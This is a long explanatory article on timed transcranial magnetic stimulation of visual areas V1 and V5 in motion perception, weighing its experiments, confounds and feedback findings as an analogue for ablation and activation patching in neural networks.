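# Timed magnetic stimulation of visual areas as an analogue for causal interventions on neural network components

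## The two kinds of intervention and what a valid comparison requires

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) disturbs a small region of the human brain from outside the head. A coil against the scalp produces a brief magnetic pulse, which induces an electric field in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. Vision scientists time single pulses relative to the appearance of an image to find out which parts of visual cortex a person needs for a task, and when. Much of this work concerns the perception of motion and two areas, V1 and V5.

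Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how artificial neural networks, such as the language models behind chatbots, compute their outputs. Researchers delete or replace the numbers that one part of a network produces, sometimes at a single layer and a single word of the input, and look for a change in the output. As with timed magnetic stimulation of the brain, they disturb one part of a system at one point in its processing and infer what that part contributes from what goes wrong. The details of both procedures determine whether they are similar enough for methods and cautions from brain research to apply to networks.

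### V1, V5 and the routes between them

V1, the primary visual cortex, lies at the back of the brain and is the main cortical entry point for signals from the eyes. These signals travel from the retina through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus. *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness* (Tapia and Beck, 2014) reports that they reach V1 about 55 to 70 ms after a stimulus appears. V1 sends signals to its neighbours V2 and V3 and to more distant areas, including V5.

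V5, which many papers call MT, lies further forward and specialises in motion. It was the first visual area outside V1 to which researchers assigned a specific function (Zeki, 2015, *Area V5*). Many of its cells respond to one direction of motion, regardless of colour. Many V1 cells converge on each V5 cell, so a V5 cell covers a larger patch of the visual field than a V1 cell does. This helps V5 register an object's overall direction of motion, whereas V1 registers the motion of the object's parts.

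The classical route to V5 runs through V1, either directly or by way of V2 and V3. Zeki gives a latency of about 60 ms for signals reaching V5 by this route. Tapia and Beck give 55 to 70 ms for V1 alone, which leaves almost no time for signals to travel from V1 to V5. Arrival times vary with the stimulus and the experimental procedure, so neither figure is fixed.

A faster route bypasses V1, carrying signals to V5 directly from the lateral geniculate nucleus and from the pulvinar, another part of the thalamus. Zeki puts its latency at about 30 ms. Anatomists have traced such connections in macaques. *A clinico-anatomical dissection of the magnocellular and parvocellular pathways* (Beyh, Rasche and colleagues, 2024) cites human recordings in which signals from very fast stimuli reached V5 up to 40 ms before V1. Stimulus speed seems to be the key factor, since direction-selective cells in V5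 prefer about 30 degrees of visual angle per second on average, compared with less than 16 in V1.

Evidence from patients also supports this. Some people with damage to V1 still consciously see fast motion in the otherwise blind part of their visual field, a condition called Riddoch syndrome. However, the symptoms alone do not prove that a signal bypassed V1. Beyh and colleagues examined a man who developed the same symptoms after surgery that damaged only the fibres leading to V1 and spared V1 itself. He judged the direction of moving checkerboards in his blind field correctly on 81 per cent of trials, and brain scans showed that his V1 still responded strongly to fast, coarse patterns.

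V5 also sends signals back to V1 through back-projections, which are connections from a later visual area to an earlier one. Researchers disagree about what this feedback does. Some think it mainly directs attention, others think it fills in the details of a scene, and according to several theories it is necessary for seeing anything consciously.

These routes make timing informative. If V5 received everything from V1 and returned nothing, a motion task would depend on V1 first and V5 shortly afterwards. A timing experiment would then measure only the delay, since the order would already be known. With the bypass, a task could depend on V5 before V1. It could also depend on V1 twice, first when signals arrive from the eye and again when back-projections return them from V5.

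### A TMS trial

The usual coil is a figure of eight. Current flows round its two loops in opposite directions, and the induced currents are strongest below the point where the loops meet. *Transcranial brain stimulation* (Rothwell, 2018) reports that the magnetic field rises to 1 tesla or more and falls again within 1 ms, and that a common coil stimulates roughly 2 to 4 square centimetres of cortex. A pulse over the back of the head therefore tends to reach V2 and even V3 along with V1, so "early visual cortex" is a safer name for the target than "V1".

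Experimenters have to locate the target in each person, starting with a scan of the participant's brain. For visual areas, they can also use phosphenes, which are flashes of light that people see without any visual stimulus when a pulse stimulates visual cortex. *Transcranial magnetic stimulation*, a short primer by O'Shea and Walsh, reports that phosphenes from V1 stand still while those from V5 often move.

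The participant then repeatedly performs a task, such as judging whether a cloud of dots drifts left or right. On each trial, the coil discharges at a set interval from the onset of the stimulus. This interval is the pulse delay (papers call it the stimulus onset asynchrony), and it is negative if the pulse comes first. The experimenter varies the delay and plots errors or response times against it. The range of delays at which stimulation impairs performance is the critical window.

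*Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation for Investigating Causal Brain-behavioral Relationships and their Time Course* (Sliwinska, Vitello and Devlin, 2014) describes a reading experiment on the left supramarginal gyrus, a region towards the side of the brain. The first step established that the region matters for the task. Five magnetic pulses over half a second slowed people by 37 ms on average when they judged whether two written words, such as "knows" and "nose", sound the same. The same pulses had no significant effect when people judged whether two words mean the same, or whether two strings of consonants match.

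To measure the timing, the experimenters replaced the train with a pair of pulses 40 ms apart, delivered at one of five delays after the word appeared. The earliest pair, at 40 and 80 ms, served as the baseline, because visual information should not have reached the region by then. Responses were slower than baseline for pairs beginning at 80, 120 and 160 ms, but not at 200 ms. Sliwinska and colleagues conclude that the region contributes between 80 and 200 ms after the word appears. Because the pairs overlap, the edges of this window are uncertain by about 40 ms.

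A pulse delay is measured from when the image appears on the screen. If signals take 60 ms to reach V1, a pulse at 100 ms disrupts V1 about 40 ms after they arrive. Because signals reach different areas at different times, the same delay disrupts those areas at different stages of processing. Sliwinska and colleagues estimate that the disruption lasts 5 to 40 ms, so timing curves resolve tens of milliseconds at best.

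A dip in the curve can have causes other than disruption of the tissue under the coil. The discharge makes a loud click, people feel it on the scalp, and it can twitch the muscles of the face. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research*, a review of such problems, cites an experiment in which sham pulses (a click without effective stimulation) on one side of the head drew people's attention towards that side, which may confound the results if the visual stimulus also appears on one side. Experimenters therefore repeat the task with the coil over a control site, where stimulation should not matter, and also stimulate the target area during a control task that should not need it.

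A control site is of little use for a timing claim unless it is stimulated at the same series of delays as the target, because side effects can vary with the delay. In *Validity of chronometric TMS for probing the time-course of word production*, responses tended to go from faster to slower as the pulse came later, whichever site the coil stimulated. Only one of the contrasts between delays was significant, but the trend resembled one that other researchers had found with sham pulses.

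### The virtual lesion

Neurologists used the same reasoning long before magnetic stimulation existed, inferring what a brain region does from what patients lose when injury destroys it. In 1917, for example, George Riddoch described soldiers with gunshot wounds to V1. Lesions can show that an ability depends on a region, whereas brain imaging only correlates activity with behaviour. But natural lesions are often large and vary from patient to patient, researchers usually have no measurements of the patient's abilities from before the injury, and the rest of the brain may have reorganised by the time of testing. A permanent lesion also can't show when during a trial a region contributes, because the region is missing throughout.

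TMS seemed to remove most of these obstacles. Anthony Barker and colleagues introduced the technique in 1985. O'Shea and Walsh cite Vahe Amassian's later experiments on the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, as the classic case. In one, a pulse shortly after three letters appeared made them hard to identify. In another, a second group of three letters followed and masked the first, which people then could not identify. A pulse about 100 ms after the second group weakened the mask, and people could identify the first group again. Permanent damage to the same cortex would presumably have prevented them from identifying either group. The result depended on disturbing the area when it was handling the second group more than the first.

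This use of TMS is called a "virtual lesion", meaning a brief, reversible removal of an area's function. Pascual-Leone, Bartres-Faz and Keenan (1999), who used the phrase in the subtitle of *Transcranial magnetic stimulation*, argued that TMS could add to imaging by establishing the causal link between brain activity and task performance. They conceded that how focal TMS is and how it works were only partly understood.

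Research on Braille reading shows what causal evidence adds to imaging. Imaging had revealed activity in the visual cortex of congenitally blind people while they read with their fingers, but the activity might have been a by-product. Rothwell recounts that pulses over visual cortex disrupted their reading but had no such effect on sighted people reading embossed letters, so the activity evidently contributed to the blind readers' ability to read.

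Sliwinska and colleagues add that, unlike studies of patients, stimulation allows participants to serve as their own controls and leaves no time for functional reorganisation. The latter is true of the slow reorganisation that follows an injury, but it leaves open how connected areas respond within the same trial. O'Shea and Walsh warn that stimulation changes activity in those areas too. They also describe the pulse as adding noise to the tissue, which is not quite what "lesion" suggests.

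### Interventions on an artificial network

An artificial neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes the results on. The activations of a part of the network are the numbers it outputs for a given input, and a forward pass is one complete run from input to output.

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Every layer computes at every position in the sequence. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between positions, for instance from a noun to a later pronoun. At each position, the layers add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream, so information can bypass any layer. To generate text, the network runs once to predict the next token, appends it to the sequence, and runs again.

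A "component" here is any part of this calculation that researchers can intervene on, whether a single neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a pattern spread over many neurons. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, an average, noise or a value from an unrelated input. If the behaviour under study then gets worse, it depended on the component, at least for those inputs.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from a run on another input. Usually one input produces the behaviour (the clean run) and a matched input does not (the corrupted run). *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a clean input containing a trigger that switches a model from English to French, and a corrupted input with noise in the trigger's place. It then measures how far patching in one activation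 from the clean run restores the French output.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) groups ablation and patching together because both replace a value inside the network during a forward pass. Researchers can replace a component's value at every token position or at only one, and replacing it at only one suggests a comparison with a timed pulse.

### Four questions about validity

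Whether timed TMS is a valid analogue for these interventions is really several questions, and the answers need not agree.

1. Is the logic of inference the same? Both methods treat a loss of performance as a sign that the system needs the component. Patching can also restore a behaviour by supplying the right activation, and TMS has no obvious counterpart to that. As O’Shea and Walsh point out, stimulating visual cortex makes people see a blur or a flash, never a country scene.

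2. Does the intervention change the component in the same way? A patch writes chosen numbers into a chosen component and touches nothing else directly. A pulse sets off activity in whatever neurons it happens to excite across a few square centimetres.

3. Is there a comparable time coordinate? Pulse delay is measured in milliseconds. A network has layers, token positions and successive forward passes, and it is not obvious which of them, if any, should stand in for the clock. One condition in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) leaves attention heads intact while the model processes the prompt and disables them only while it produces the answer, which is a timed lesion of a sort.

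4. Does the rest of the system respond alike? Other parts of a brain or a network may partly make up for the disturbance, or may fail because of it although nothing is wrong with them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, see this problem in both fields.

A failure on one question does not invalidate the whole comparison. For example, if networks had no good counterpart to pulse delay, the rules for choosing a control site might still carry over, but an argument from the order of two critical windows would not. Even a convincing counterpart would be of limited help if a pulse and a patch affected their targets so differently that the same loss of performance meant different things.

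Published comparisons mostly concern brain lesions and stimulation in general. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) compares activation patching with optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically targeted neurons. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares damaged language models with people who have lost language abilities through brain injury. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares the two fields' methods more broadly and notes that interpretability researchers avoid some of the pitfalls neuroscientists face in decoding information from brain activity, because they can make precise causal manipulations of networks. No published study appears to compare timed TMS directly with activation patching.

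## When V1 and V5 are needed

### The dip at 100 ms

Amassian's experiment, published in 1989, produced the first timing curve for human vision. Participants saw three letters and reported as many as they could, and the experiment varied the delay between the letters and the magnetic pulse. *The chronometry of visual perception* (de Graaf, Koivisto and colleagues, 2014) reports that participants identified none of the letters when the pulse came 80 or 100 ms after the letters appeared, and nearly all when it came before 60 ms or after 140 ms. At 60 and 120 ms, they did moderately well.

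The most disruptive pulses came 10 to 45 ms after visual signals usually reach V1. Amassian's group also showed that blinks and distraction by the coil's click could not fully explain the result. When they moved the coil sideways or upwards, people missed different letters, whereas a blink would have hidden all three equally. The change matched the way early visual cortex maps the visual field.

De Graaf and colleagues report that every experiment of this type they know of has reproduced the dip at about 100 ms. Its start and end are less consistent. The dip begins earlier with stronger pulses or brighter stimuli, and in one experiment it peaked earlier for striped patterns than for faces. De Graaf and colleagues also doubt that a window from 60 to 140 ms reflects a single process, since signals may have time to travel to higher areas and back within it.

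Even careful aiming does not confine the disturbance to V1. One research group aimed the coil at V1 using a map of each participant's visual cortex, then modelled the electric field. In about half the participants, the field was stronger in V2 than in V1. Selectively stimulating V2 is also enough to suppress vision, so the dip need not come from V1.

There may also be an earlier dip. Between 1999 and 2003, Corthout and colleagues repeatedly found that pulses at 20 to 40 ms impaired vision. If that is right, the early dip could reflect the first signals from the eye, and the dip at 100 ms could reflect signals returning from higher areas. The early dip comes before the usual estimates of when signals reach V1, but recordings from inside monkey and human brains have detected some activity there sooner.

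Few other groups have found this early dip. One saw it at 15 to 45 ms with colourless stimuli but not with coloured ones, and another saw it in one participant out of three. De Graaf's own laboratory failed to find it in two studies and later found inconclusive signs of it in some participants. Targeting V1 with individual brain maps did not produce it either. De Graaf and colleagues point out that the dip should be easy to find with any stimulus if the pulse disrupts the first pass of signals through the cortex, because all visual information goes through that stage.

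### Temporary motion blindness

Amassian's curve was measured with stationary letters, so it provides no evidence about V5. Beckers and Hömberg (1992), in *Cerebral visual motion blindness*, stimulated a region about 1 cm across at the position of V5 and found that people temporarily lost the ability to see motion. Pulses over V1 had a weaker effect, which appeared 70 to 80 ms after the stimulus.

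Beckers and Hömberg concluded that the V1 pulses had disrupted signals returning from V5. They reasoned that people need V5 to see coherent motion and need its return signals to V1 to see motion consciously. However, the second premise is disputed, and the experiment did not test it. Signals from the eye reach V1 only slightly before 70 ms, so the pulses could equally have disrupted those signals on their way to V5.

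Beckers and Zeki compared the two areas again in *The consequences of inactivating areas V1 and V5 on visual motion perception* (1995), using dots that moved at 11.5 degrees of visual angle per second. Pulses over V5 impaired judgements of direction only if they came between 20 ms before the motion began and 10 ms after. Pulses over V1 impaired them later, at about 60 to 70 ms after the motion began. The critical window for V5 therefore closed about 50 ms before the one for V1 opened, the reverse of the order expected if V5 depended entirely on V1.

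Few people have been studied with complete motion blindness of this kind. In the systematic review *Akinetopsia*, Browne, Krabbendam and Blom (2025) found six publications in which brain stimulation made people motion-blind, with 27 participants in total, 25 of whom received magnetic stimulation. Most later timing experiments have measured smaller effects, typically a drop in accuracy of several percentage points.

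### Does a fast route explain the early window?

Zeki explains the order of the windows by the fast route that bypasses V1, with its latency of about 30 ms.

This explains why V5 came first, but not the exact times. All the effective V5 pulses came 20 to 50 ms before the signals were due. If a pulse disabled V5 only for an instant, V5 would have recovered by the time it was needed.

One possible answer is that the disruption outlasts the pulse. Sliwinska and colleagues give an estimate of 5 to 40 ms. If that is right, a pulse at the onset of motion could still be disturbing V5 30 ms after onset, but a pulse 20 ms before onset could not. Other estimates are much longer. In recordings from cats, a pulse altered visual responses for up to 200 ms.

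A lasting effect makes the end of the window harder to explain. Pulses at 20 or 30 ms would have disrupted V5 just as the signals arrived, so they should have been at least as harmful as earlier ones, but the window ended at 10 ms. If V5 is needed only when the signals arrive, the harm would have to begin about 20 ms after the pulse and end about 50 ms after it. That is possible, but the fast route alone gives no reason to expect this timing.

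Laycock and colleagues (2007) also found that V5 pulses around the onset of motion impaired performance. They attributed the effect of pulses just after onset to the fast route, and suggested that earlier pulses disturbed attention or expectation. Stevens, McGraw and colleagues (2009) object in *Temporal characteristics of global motion processing revealed by transcranial magnetic stimulation* that a general disturbance of this kind should not be confined to certain delays. It should also occur when the coil is over another part of the head, but in their experiment it did not occur there.

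### Blinks

A simpler explanation for some early effects is that the pulse made participants blink, which it can do by startling them or by stimulating a facial nerve. The eyelid takes tens of milliseconds to cover the pupil, so a pulse shortly before the stimulus could close the eye just as the stimulus appears.

Sack and colleagues (2006) found that V5 pulses impaired motion perception when delivered 30 to 40 ms before the motion began or 130 to 150 ms after. They thought the early effect was probably due to blinks. Corthout and colleagues examined whether blinks could also explain two dips in performance that they had found with pulses delivered over early visual cortex before the stimulus. They concluded that blinks almost certainly caused the dip at about −50 to −40 ms, but almost certainly did not cause the one at about −10 ms.

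When De Graaf's laboratory recorded eye muscle activity and discarded every trial with a blink, the impairment from pulses at −80 to −40 ms shrank but did not disappear. In a later experiment, pulses at −20 ms impaired vision only in the part of the visual field that corresponded to the stimulated cortex, as expected if they acted directly on that cortex. The effects of pulses at −50 ms were not specific to one location.

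Blinks therefore explain some of the effects of early pulses, and are a greater concern at −50 ms than at −20 ms. That is mildly reassuring about the window Beckers and Zeki found for V5, although these checks concerned early visual cortex.

### Two windows for V5

Stevens and colleagues sampled the delays much more finely than earlier experimenters had. Five people judged whether a cloud of dots moved up or down. The researchers set the proportion of dots moving together for each person so that about 75 per cent of answers were correct without stimulation. They delivered single pulses over V5 at 40 delays, about 13 ms apart, from 266 ms before the coherent motion began to 253 ms after. Each person completed 100 trials at every delay, and testing took about six months.

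The curves had two dips. The first was broad and centred about 70 ms before the motion began, where accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. The second was narrower and centred about 146 ms after the motion began, with a drop of about 7 points. Performance between the two was normal. The timing of the first dip varied considerably between the five participants, so its average position is uncertain by about 55 ms either way.

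Blinks do not seem to explain the first dip. Pulses over motor cortex, at the delay that had been worst for each participant, had no significant effect on accuracy. Video recordings of two participants showed fewer blinks after V5 pulses than after pulses over motor cortex. Making the dots fainter increased the first dip to about 23 points, and there is no obvious reason why a blink should interfere more with seeing faint dots.

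Stevens and colleagues suggest that the early pulses over V5 disrupted V1 instead of V5, by setting off activity that travelled back to V1 and interfered with the first motion signals there. The later dip would then reflect direct interference with V5. In their fitted model, signals take about 30 ms to reach V1 and another 75 ms to pass between V1 and V5 in either direction. Disturbance from a V5 pulse 45 ms before the motion would then reach V1 at 30 ms, along with the first signals from the eye.

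The model also fits the results with fainter dots. Faint stimuli slow the signals from the eye, but they should not slow a disturbance that begins in V5. The late dip came about 23 ms later, while the early one showed no consistent shift. However, 75 ms is a long time for activity to travel between V5 and V1. Stevens and colleagues cite a recording in which the effect of a pulse reached the opposite side of the brain within 20 ms.

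They also mention that the pulse might produce a phosphene that persists and masks the motion when it arrives. This explanation needs no feedback to V1. It would also explain why the pulse did more harm when the dots were faint, although only one of the five participants readily saw moving phosphenes.

Another complication is that randomly moving dots had already been visible for 267 ms at "onset", the moment when some of them began to move together. A pulse at −70 ms therefore stimulated visual areas that were already processing motion, so its effect does not show that a pulse can impair motion perception before anything is visible.

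### Fast and slow motion

If the fast route carries mainly fast motion, the critical window for V5 should depend on speed. *Decoupling of Early V5 Motion Processing from Visual Awareness* (Grasso, Làdavas and colleagues, 2018) tested this. Twelve people judged whether dots moved left or right at either 23 or 4.4 degrees per second. The experimenters adjusted the proportion of dots moving together so that both speeds were equally difficult. They delivered pairs of pulses, 27 ms apart, at six delays between 27 and 160 ms. They excluded trials with blinks and compared the results with sham pulses.

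Grasso and colleagues measured performance by dividing average response time by the proportion of correct answers, so higher scores are worse. For fast motion, V5 pulses raised the score from 898 to 1,004 ms at a delay of 53 ms. For slow motion, they raised it from 784 to 884 ms at a delay of 80 ms. The same pulses had no effect when the dots were still. V5 pulses also impaired performance for fast motion at a delay of 160 ms, which Grasso and colleagues tentatively attribute to feedback from higher areas.

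A fast route would produce this difference between the two speeds, but the difference is only one step between the delays tested. The pairs also overlap. If the delay refers to the first pulse of each pair, the pair at 53 ms included a second pulse at 80 ms. The experiment therefore supports an earlier window for fast motion but doesn't measure the difference precisely. It also doesn't confirm an arrival time of 30 ms, because the pair at 27 ms had no significant effect at either speed.

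Grasso and colleagues also asked participants how clearly they had seen the motion. For slow motion, people whose performance suffered more from the pulses also reported seeing it less clearly. For fast motion, there was no such relationship at any of the delays that affected performance. They take this as a sign that fast motion reaches V5 by a route that contributes little to awareness, but a correlation across 12 people is weak evidence.

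Pulses over early visual cortex impaired judgements at both speeds, with no significant difference between delays, and also worsened performance with stationary dots. The experimenters therefore could not compare when V1 was needed for each speed.

Other evidence for a separate route for fast motion is mixed. A patient with damage to V5 on both sides of the brain could still see slow motion but had trouble with fast motion. One recording study in humans found that V5 responded before V1 to fast motion and after V1 to slow motion. A later study with a wider variety of stimuli found no early V5 response. In monkeys, one group found that cells in a motion area near V5 responded to fast motion after 52 ms and to slow motion after 60 ms, a much smaller gap than the one in Grasso's experiment. *Motion discrimination in cortically blind patients* reports that damage to V1 severely impaired motion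 perception, and concludes that this is inconsistent with a bypass specialised for fast motion.

Speed also fails to explain why earlier experiments disagree. The following table orders several of them by the speed of the dots.

| Experiment | Speed (degrees per second) | V5 pulse delays that impaired performance (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Laycock and colleagues | 1.75 | −42 to 10; 158 |
| Stevens and colleagues | 1.76 | about −70; about 146 |
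| Grasso and colleagues, slow dots | 4.4 | 80 |
| Beckers and Hömberg | 4.5 | early, around onset |
| Sack and colleagues | 9 | −40 to −30; 130 to 150 |
| Beckers and Zeki | 11.5 | −20 to 10 |
| Grasso and colleagues, fast dots | 23 | 53; 160 |
| Hotson and Anand (1999) | 30 | later than 100 |

Some of the slowest dots produced some of the earliest windows, and the fastest dots produced only a late one. Differences in contrast, pulse strength and coil position may hide an effect of speed. Some experimenters would also have missed a window because they did not test the relevant delays. Stevens and colleagues think this is the main reason several earlier studies found only an early or only a late window.

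Papers can report different times for the same result. Stevens and colleagues give −42 to 10 ms for the early window that Laycock's group found, while *An fMRI-Neuronavigated Chronometric TMS Investigation of V5 and Intraparietal Cortex* (Alexander, Laycock and colleagues, 2018) gives 0 to 30 ms. Laycock's group used pairs of pulses and, according to Stevens and colleagues, did not specify how they defined the delay. Whether the window begins before the stimulus may therefore depend partly on which pulse the delay is measured from.

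### An experiment with no V5 window

Alexander and colleagues found no critical window for V5. Their nine participants had to say which quarter of the screen contained a patch of dots moving together among randomly moving dots. Pairs of pulses 5 ms apart came at delays from 0 to 180 ms, in steps of 30 ms. Accuracy did not differ significantly between delays when the coil was over V5.

The task required people to notice and locate motion, not to judge its direction, so it may depend on V5 less or at different times. The stimulation was also weaker than planned, because participants found strong pulses over V5 uncomfortable and some had muscle twitches. The average strength over V5 was about 46 per cent of the machine's maximum, compared with 58 to 59 per cent over two parietal areas in the same experiment. Laycock's group had used 60 per cent over V5 with a similar set-up.

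The analysis could also detect only differences between delays, because the researchers expressed each person's accuracy relative to that person's average across all delays. An impairment of equal size at every delay would not have shown up. No delay stood out in a small sample with fairly weak pulses, which is little evidence that people can do the task without V5.

### Bursts during brain imaging

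In *Causal disconnectomics of motion perception networks*, Raffin, Salamanca‐Giron and colleagues (2025) combined stimulation with brain imaging. Sixteen people had a session with the coil over early visual cortex, and all but one returned for a session with the coil over V5. Another 15 people received stimulation over motor cortex, outside the scanner, as a control.

Dots appeared for 50 to 84 ms and either stayed still or moved left or right. Participants rated how clearly they had seen motion. If they had seen any, they also judged its direction. The experimenters chose a display duration for each person that gave about 70 per cent accuracy without stimulation. On trials with stimulation, the coil delivered three pulses 100 ms apart.

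The early burst began when signals were expected to arrive, at 60 ms for early visual cortex and 30 ms for V5. The V5 time assumes that signals take the fast route. The late burst began at 100 ms for early visual cortex and 130 ms for V5.

| Site | Burst | Pulses (ms after onset) | Judgements of direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex | Early | 60, 160, 260 | worse |
| Early visual cortex | Late | 100, 200, 300 | no significant change |
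| V5 | Early | 30, 130, 230 | worse |
| V5 | Late | 130, 230, 330 | worse |
| Motor cortex | Early | 60, 160, 260 | no significant change |
| Motor cortex | Late | 100, 200, 300 | no significant change |

None of the bursts significantly affected how well people distinguished moving dots from stationary ones. This suggests that the bursts left people able to see that something moved but less able to tell which way. Raffin and colleagues propose that different groups of cells support detecting motion and judging its direction, and that the stimulation mainly affected the cells that encode direction.

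The motor cortex bursts are an incomplete control for side effects of the V5 bursts, such as distraction by the click. They used the delays for early visual cortex, so none started at 30 or 130 ms. The control participants were also different people, tested in a quieter setting than a scanner.

The scans measured blood oxygenation, an indirect sign of neural activity. At both sites, activity under the coil increased when an early burst coincided with moving dots. Participants judged direction less well while the stimulated area was more active, which does not fit the idea that the pulses simply switched it off. Raffin and colleagues suggest that the pulses may have added noise, reduced inhibition or caused nearby cells to compensate, but their data cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

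Activity also changed far from the coil. The networks associated with V5 stimulation extended into parietal and frontal areas, whereas those associated with stimulation of early visual cortex mostly stayed within visual cortex. Raffin and colleagues then divided the brain into 90 regions and calculated how directly their activity was linked. The links were less direct in the V5 sessions, and the researchers concluded that the brain copes better with a disturbance to early visual cortex than to V5.

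The data don't fully support that conclusion. The calculation used whole sessions, including trials without pulses, and the V5 session always came second, so the difference could reflect the session as well as the stimulation. Raffin and colleagues also report that early V5 bursts reduced accuracy more in people with less tightly clustered networks. This was the only significant result among 24 predictors in four analyses, and it came from an analysis that included just 13 people and was not significant overall.

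The length of the bursts also limits what the experiment can show about timing, because the early and late V5 bursts both included pulses at 130 and 230 ms. The early burst might have impaired performance only because of those later pulses, so its effect does not show that people need V5 at 30 ms. The late burst shows that disturbing V5 from 130 ms onwards is enough to impair judgements of direction, which agrees with the later windows that Sack's and Stevens's groups found.

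The two bursts over early visual cortex had no pulses in common, so their different effects are more informative. The pulse at 60 ms may have been the harmful one, although the experiment can't separate its effect from those of the pulses at 160 and 260 ms. The late burst's lack of a significant effect is more surprising, because that burst began at 100 ms, when Amassian's participants could not identify a single letter.

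The strength of the pulses may explain this. Raffin and colleagues kept them below the level that produces phosphenes. De Graaf and colleagues cite an experiment in which pulses just below that level improved vision, while stronger pulses impaired it. The tasks also differed, and identifying letters requires finer detail than judging which way dots move. Without a test of both tasks at the same pulse strength, the lack of an effect at 100 ms does not show that early visual cortex was no longer needed to judge direction.

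## Whether V5 must send signals back to V1

Beckers and Hömberg assumed that people see motion consciously only if V5 sends signals back to V1. Timed pulses can test this. If the assumption is right, an early pulse over V1 should impair motion perception, as should a slightly later pulse over V5 and another over V1 when V5's signals return. If fast motion reaches V5 by a route that avoids V1, the early V1 pulse might have no effect, but the late one should still impair perception.

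De Graaf and colleagues use "feedforward–feedback hypothesis" for the general idea that early visual cortex matters when signals first arrive (feedforward) and again when higher areas send signals back (feedback). The name covers several rival theories of what the feedback does, including one in which it lets the brain check an interpretation against the original input. All of them predict a second window in which V1 matters, so finding one would not show which theory is right.

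The best-known theory that ties awareness to feedback is Lamme's. *Why is “blindsight” blind?* (Silvanto, 2015) describes signals reaching V1 at 40 ms and higher areas at 60 ms, before the person is aware of anything. In this theory, awareness depends on an exchange of signals between the areas, which begins at about 100 ms.

Much of this is based on recordings from monkeys. When a textured figure appears on a textured background, V1 cells respond at 50 ms to the direction of the line segments, at 80 ms to the figure's edge and at 100 ms to its interior. Only the late activity matches what the monkey reports. Other experimenters inactivated V5 and found that V1 cells responded less to moving bars, especially faint ones. Silvanto and Campana point out in *Awareness in primary visual cortex* that these animals were anaesthetised, so the effect may have little to do with awareness in particular.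 The effect was also present from the start of the V1 response. If feedback acts that early, the two V1 windows could merge into one.

### Phosphenes that start in V5

Most patients without V1 report seeing nothing in the affected part of the visual field, although some can point to objects there or guess their features, an ability known as blindsight. Silvanto suspects that Riddoch's patients, who did see motion, had only partial damage to V1.

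In 2000, Cowey and Walsh stimulated the visual areas beyond V1 in GY, a man who had lost almost all of V1 on the left. He saw phosphenes when the coil was over his intact hemisphere but none when it was over the damaged one. Another person, blind from an injury below the cortex but with V1 intact, did see phosphenes. This suggested that GY saw none on the damaged side because V1 was missing, not because he was blind. But V1 is also the main source of signals to V5, and after surgeons remove V1 in monkeys, few V5 cells remain selective for the direction of motion and their responses are sluggish. GY's V5 may therefore have been too impaired to produce a phosphene.

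Pascual-Leone and Walsh (2001) avoided this problem by working with healthy people and two coils. One coil delivered a pulse over V5 strong enough to make the participant see a moving phosphene. The other delivered a pulse over V1 too weak to produce a phosphene on its own. The experimenters varied the interval between the pulses. When the V1 pulse closely followed the V5 pulse, the phosphene stopped moving or disappeared.

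Tapia and Beck report that the V1 pulse was effective 5 to 45 ms after the V5 pulse, with the strongest effect at 25 ms, while de Graaf and colleagues give an interval of 30 to 40 ms. In both accounts, the V1 pulse had to follow the V5 pulse.

The coil activated V5 directly, so the second pulse could not have worked by cutting off signals on their way from the eye. This is the main advantage of using a phosphene here instead of a real stimulus. *Behavior in Oblivion*, a review of unconscious perception, describes the result as the first empirical evidence that conscious vision needs signals to return to V1.

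The order of the pulses suggests that the V1 pulse did not disrupt the phosphene by sending a disturbance forward to V5. Tapia and Beck report that V1 pulses interfered only when they came after the V5 pulse. A disturbance that takes some milliseconds to reach V5 should also interfere if it leaves V1 slightly before the V5 pulse.

The interval is also hard to reconcile with the model by Stevens and colleagues, in which signals take 75 ms to travel between the two areas. At that speed, a V1 pulse 25 ms after the V5 pulse would come 50 ms before the signal from V5 reached V1. Tapia and Beck cite recordings in which stimulation of parietal cortex, which is farther forward, produced activity at the back of the brain 20 to 40 ms later.

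### A weak V5 pulse changes a V1 phosphene

Silvanto, Cowey and colleagues (2005), in *Striate cortex (V1) activity gates awareness of motion*, reversed the pulse strengths. The V5 pulse was too weak to produce a phosphene, and the V1 pulse alone produced a stationary one. When the V5 pulse came 10 to 50 ms before the V1 pulse, participants saw a phosphene that was larger and moved, as phosphenes from V5 do.

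General interference could explain why a second pulse abolishes a percept, but it is harder to see how it would give a stationary flash the size and movement typical of V5. Silvanto and colleagues infer that back-projections influence the information in V1, and that V1 determines whether the information reaches awareness. Silvanto and Campana stress that the strength of the V1 pulse, not the V5 pulse, determined whether people became aware of activity in V5.

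They compare this with a brain imaging experiment in which people tried to detect a faint pattern. V1 activity followed what people believed they saw, since it was higher when they reported the pattern than when they did not, even on trials with no pattern.

However, the order of the pulses allows another explanation. The strong V1 pulse must have sent activity forward to V5, where the weak pulse had just made cells more excitable. V5 might then have crossed its threshold and produced a moving phosphene without sending anything back to V1. Pascual-Leone and Walsh's experiment is therefore better evidence that V1 is needed after V5, while the reverse design is better evidence that the two areas jointly shape what people see.

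### The sequence with real motion

Neither experiment used a visual stimulus. Silvanto, Lavie and Walsh (2005) showed people moving dots and asked whether they were aware of the motion. They stimulated early visual cortex or V5 at a range of delays. As predicted, pulses over early visual cortex impaired awareness first, then pulses over V5, then pulses over early visual cortex again. Pulses over either area had no effect at the delays when pulses over the other impaired awareness.

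This is a double dissociation in time, and it rules out some less interesting explanations. If people were just more easily distracted at certain moments, pulses over both sites would impair performance at the same delays. If the coil were just more effective or more unpleasant over one site, pulses there would impair performance more at every delay.

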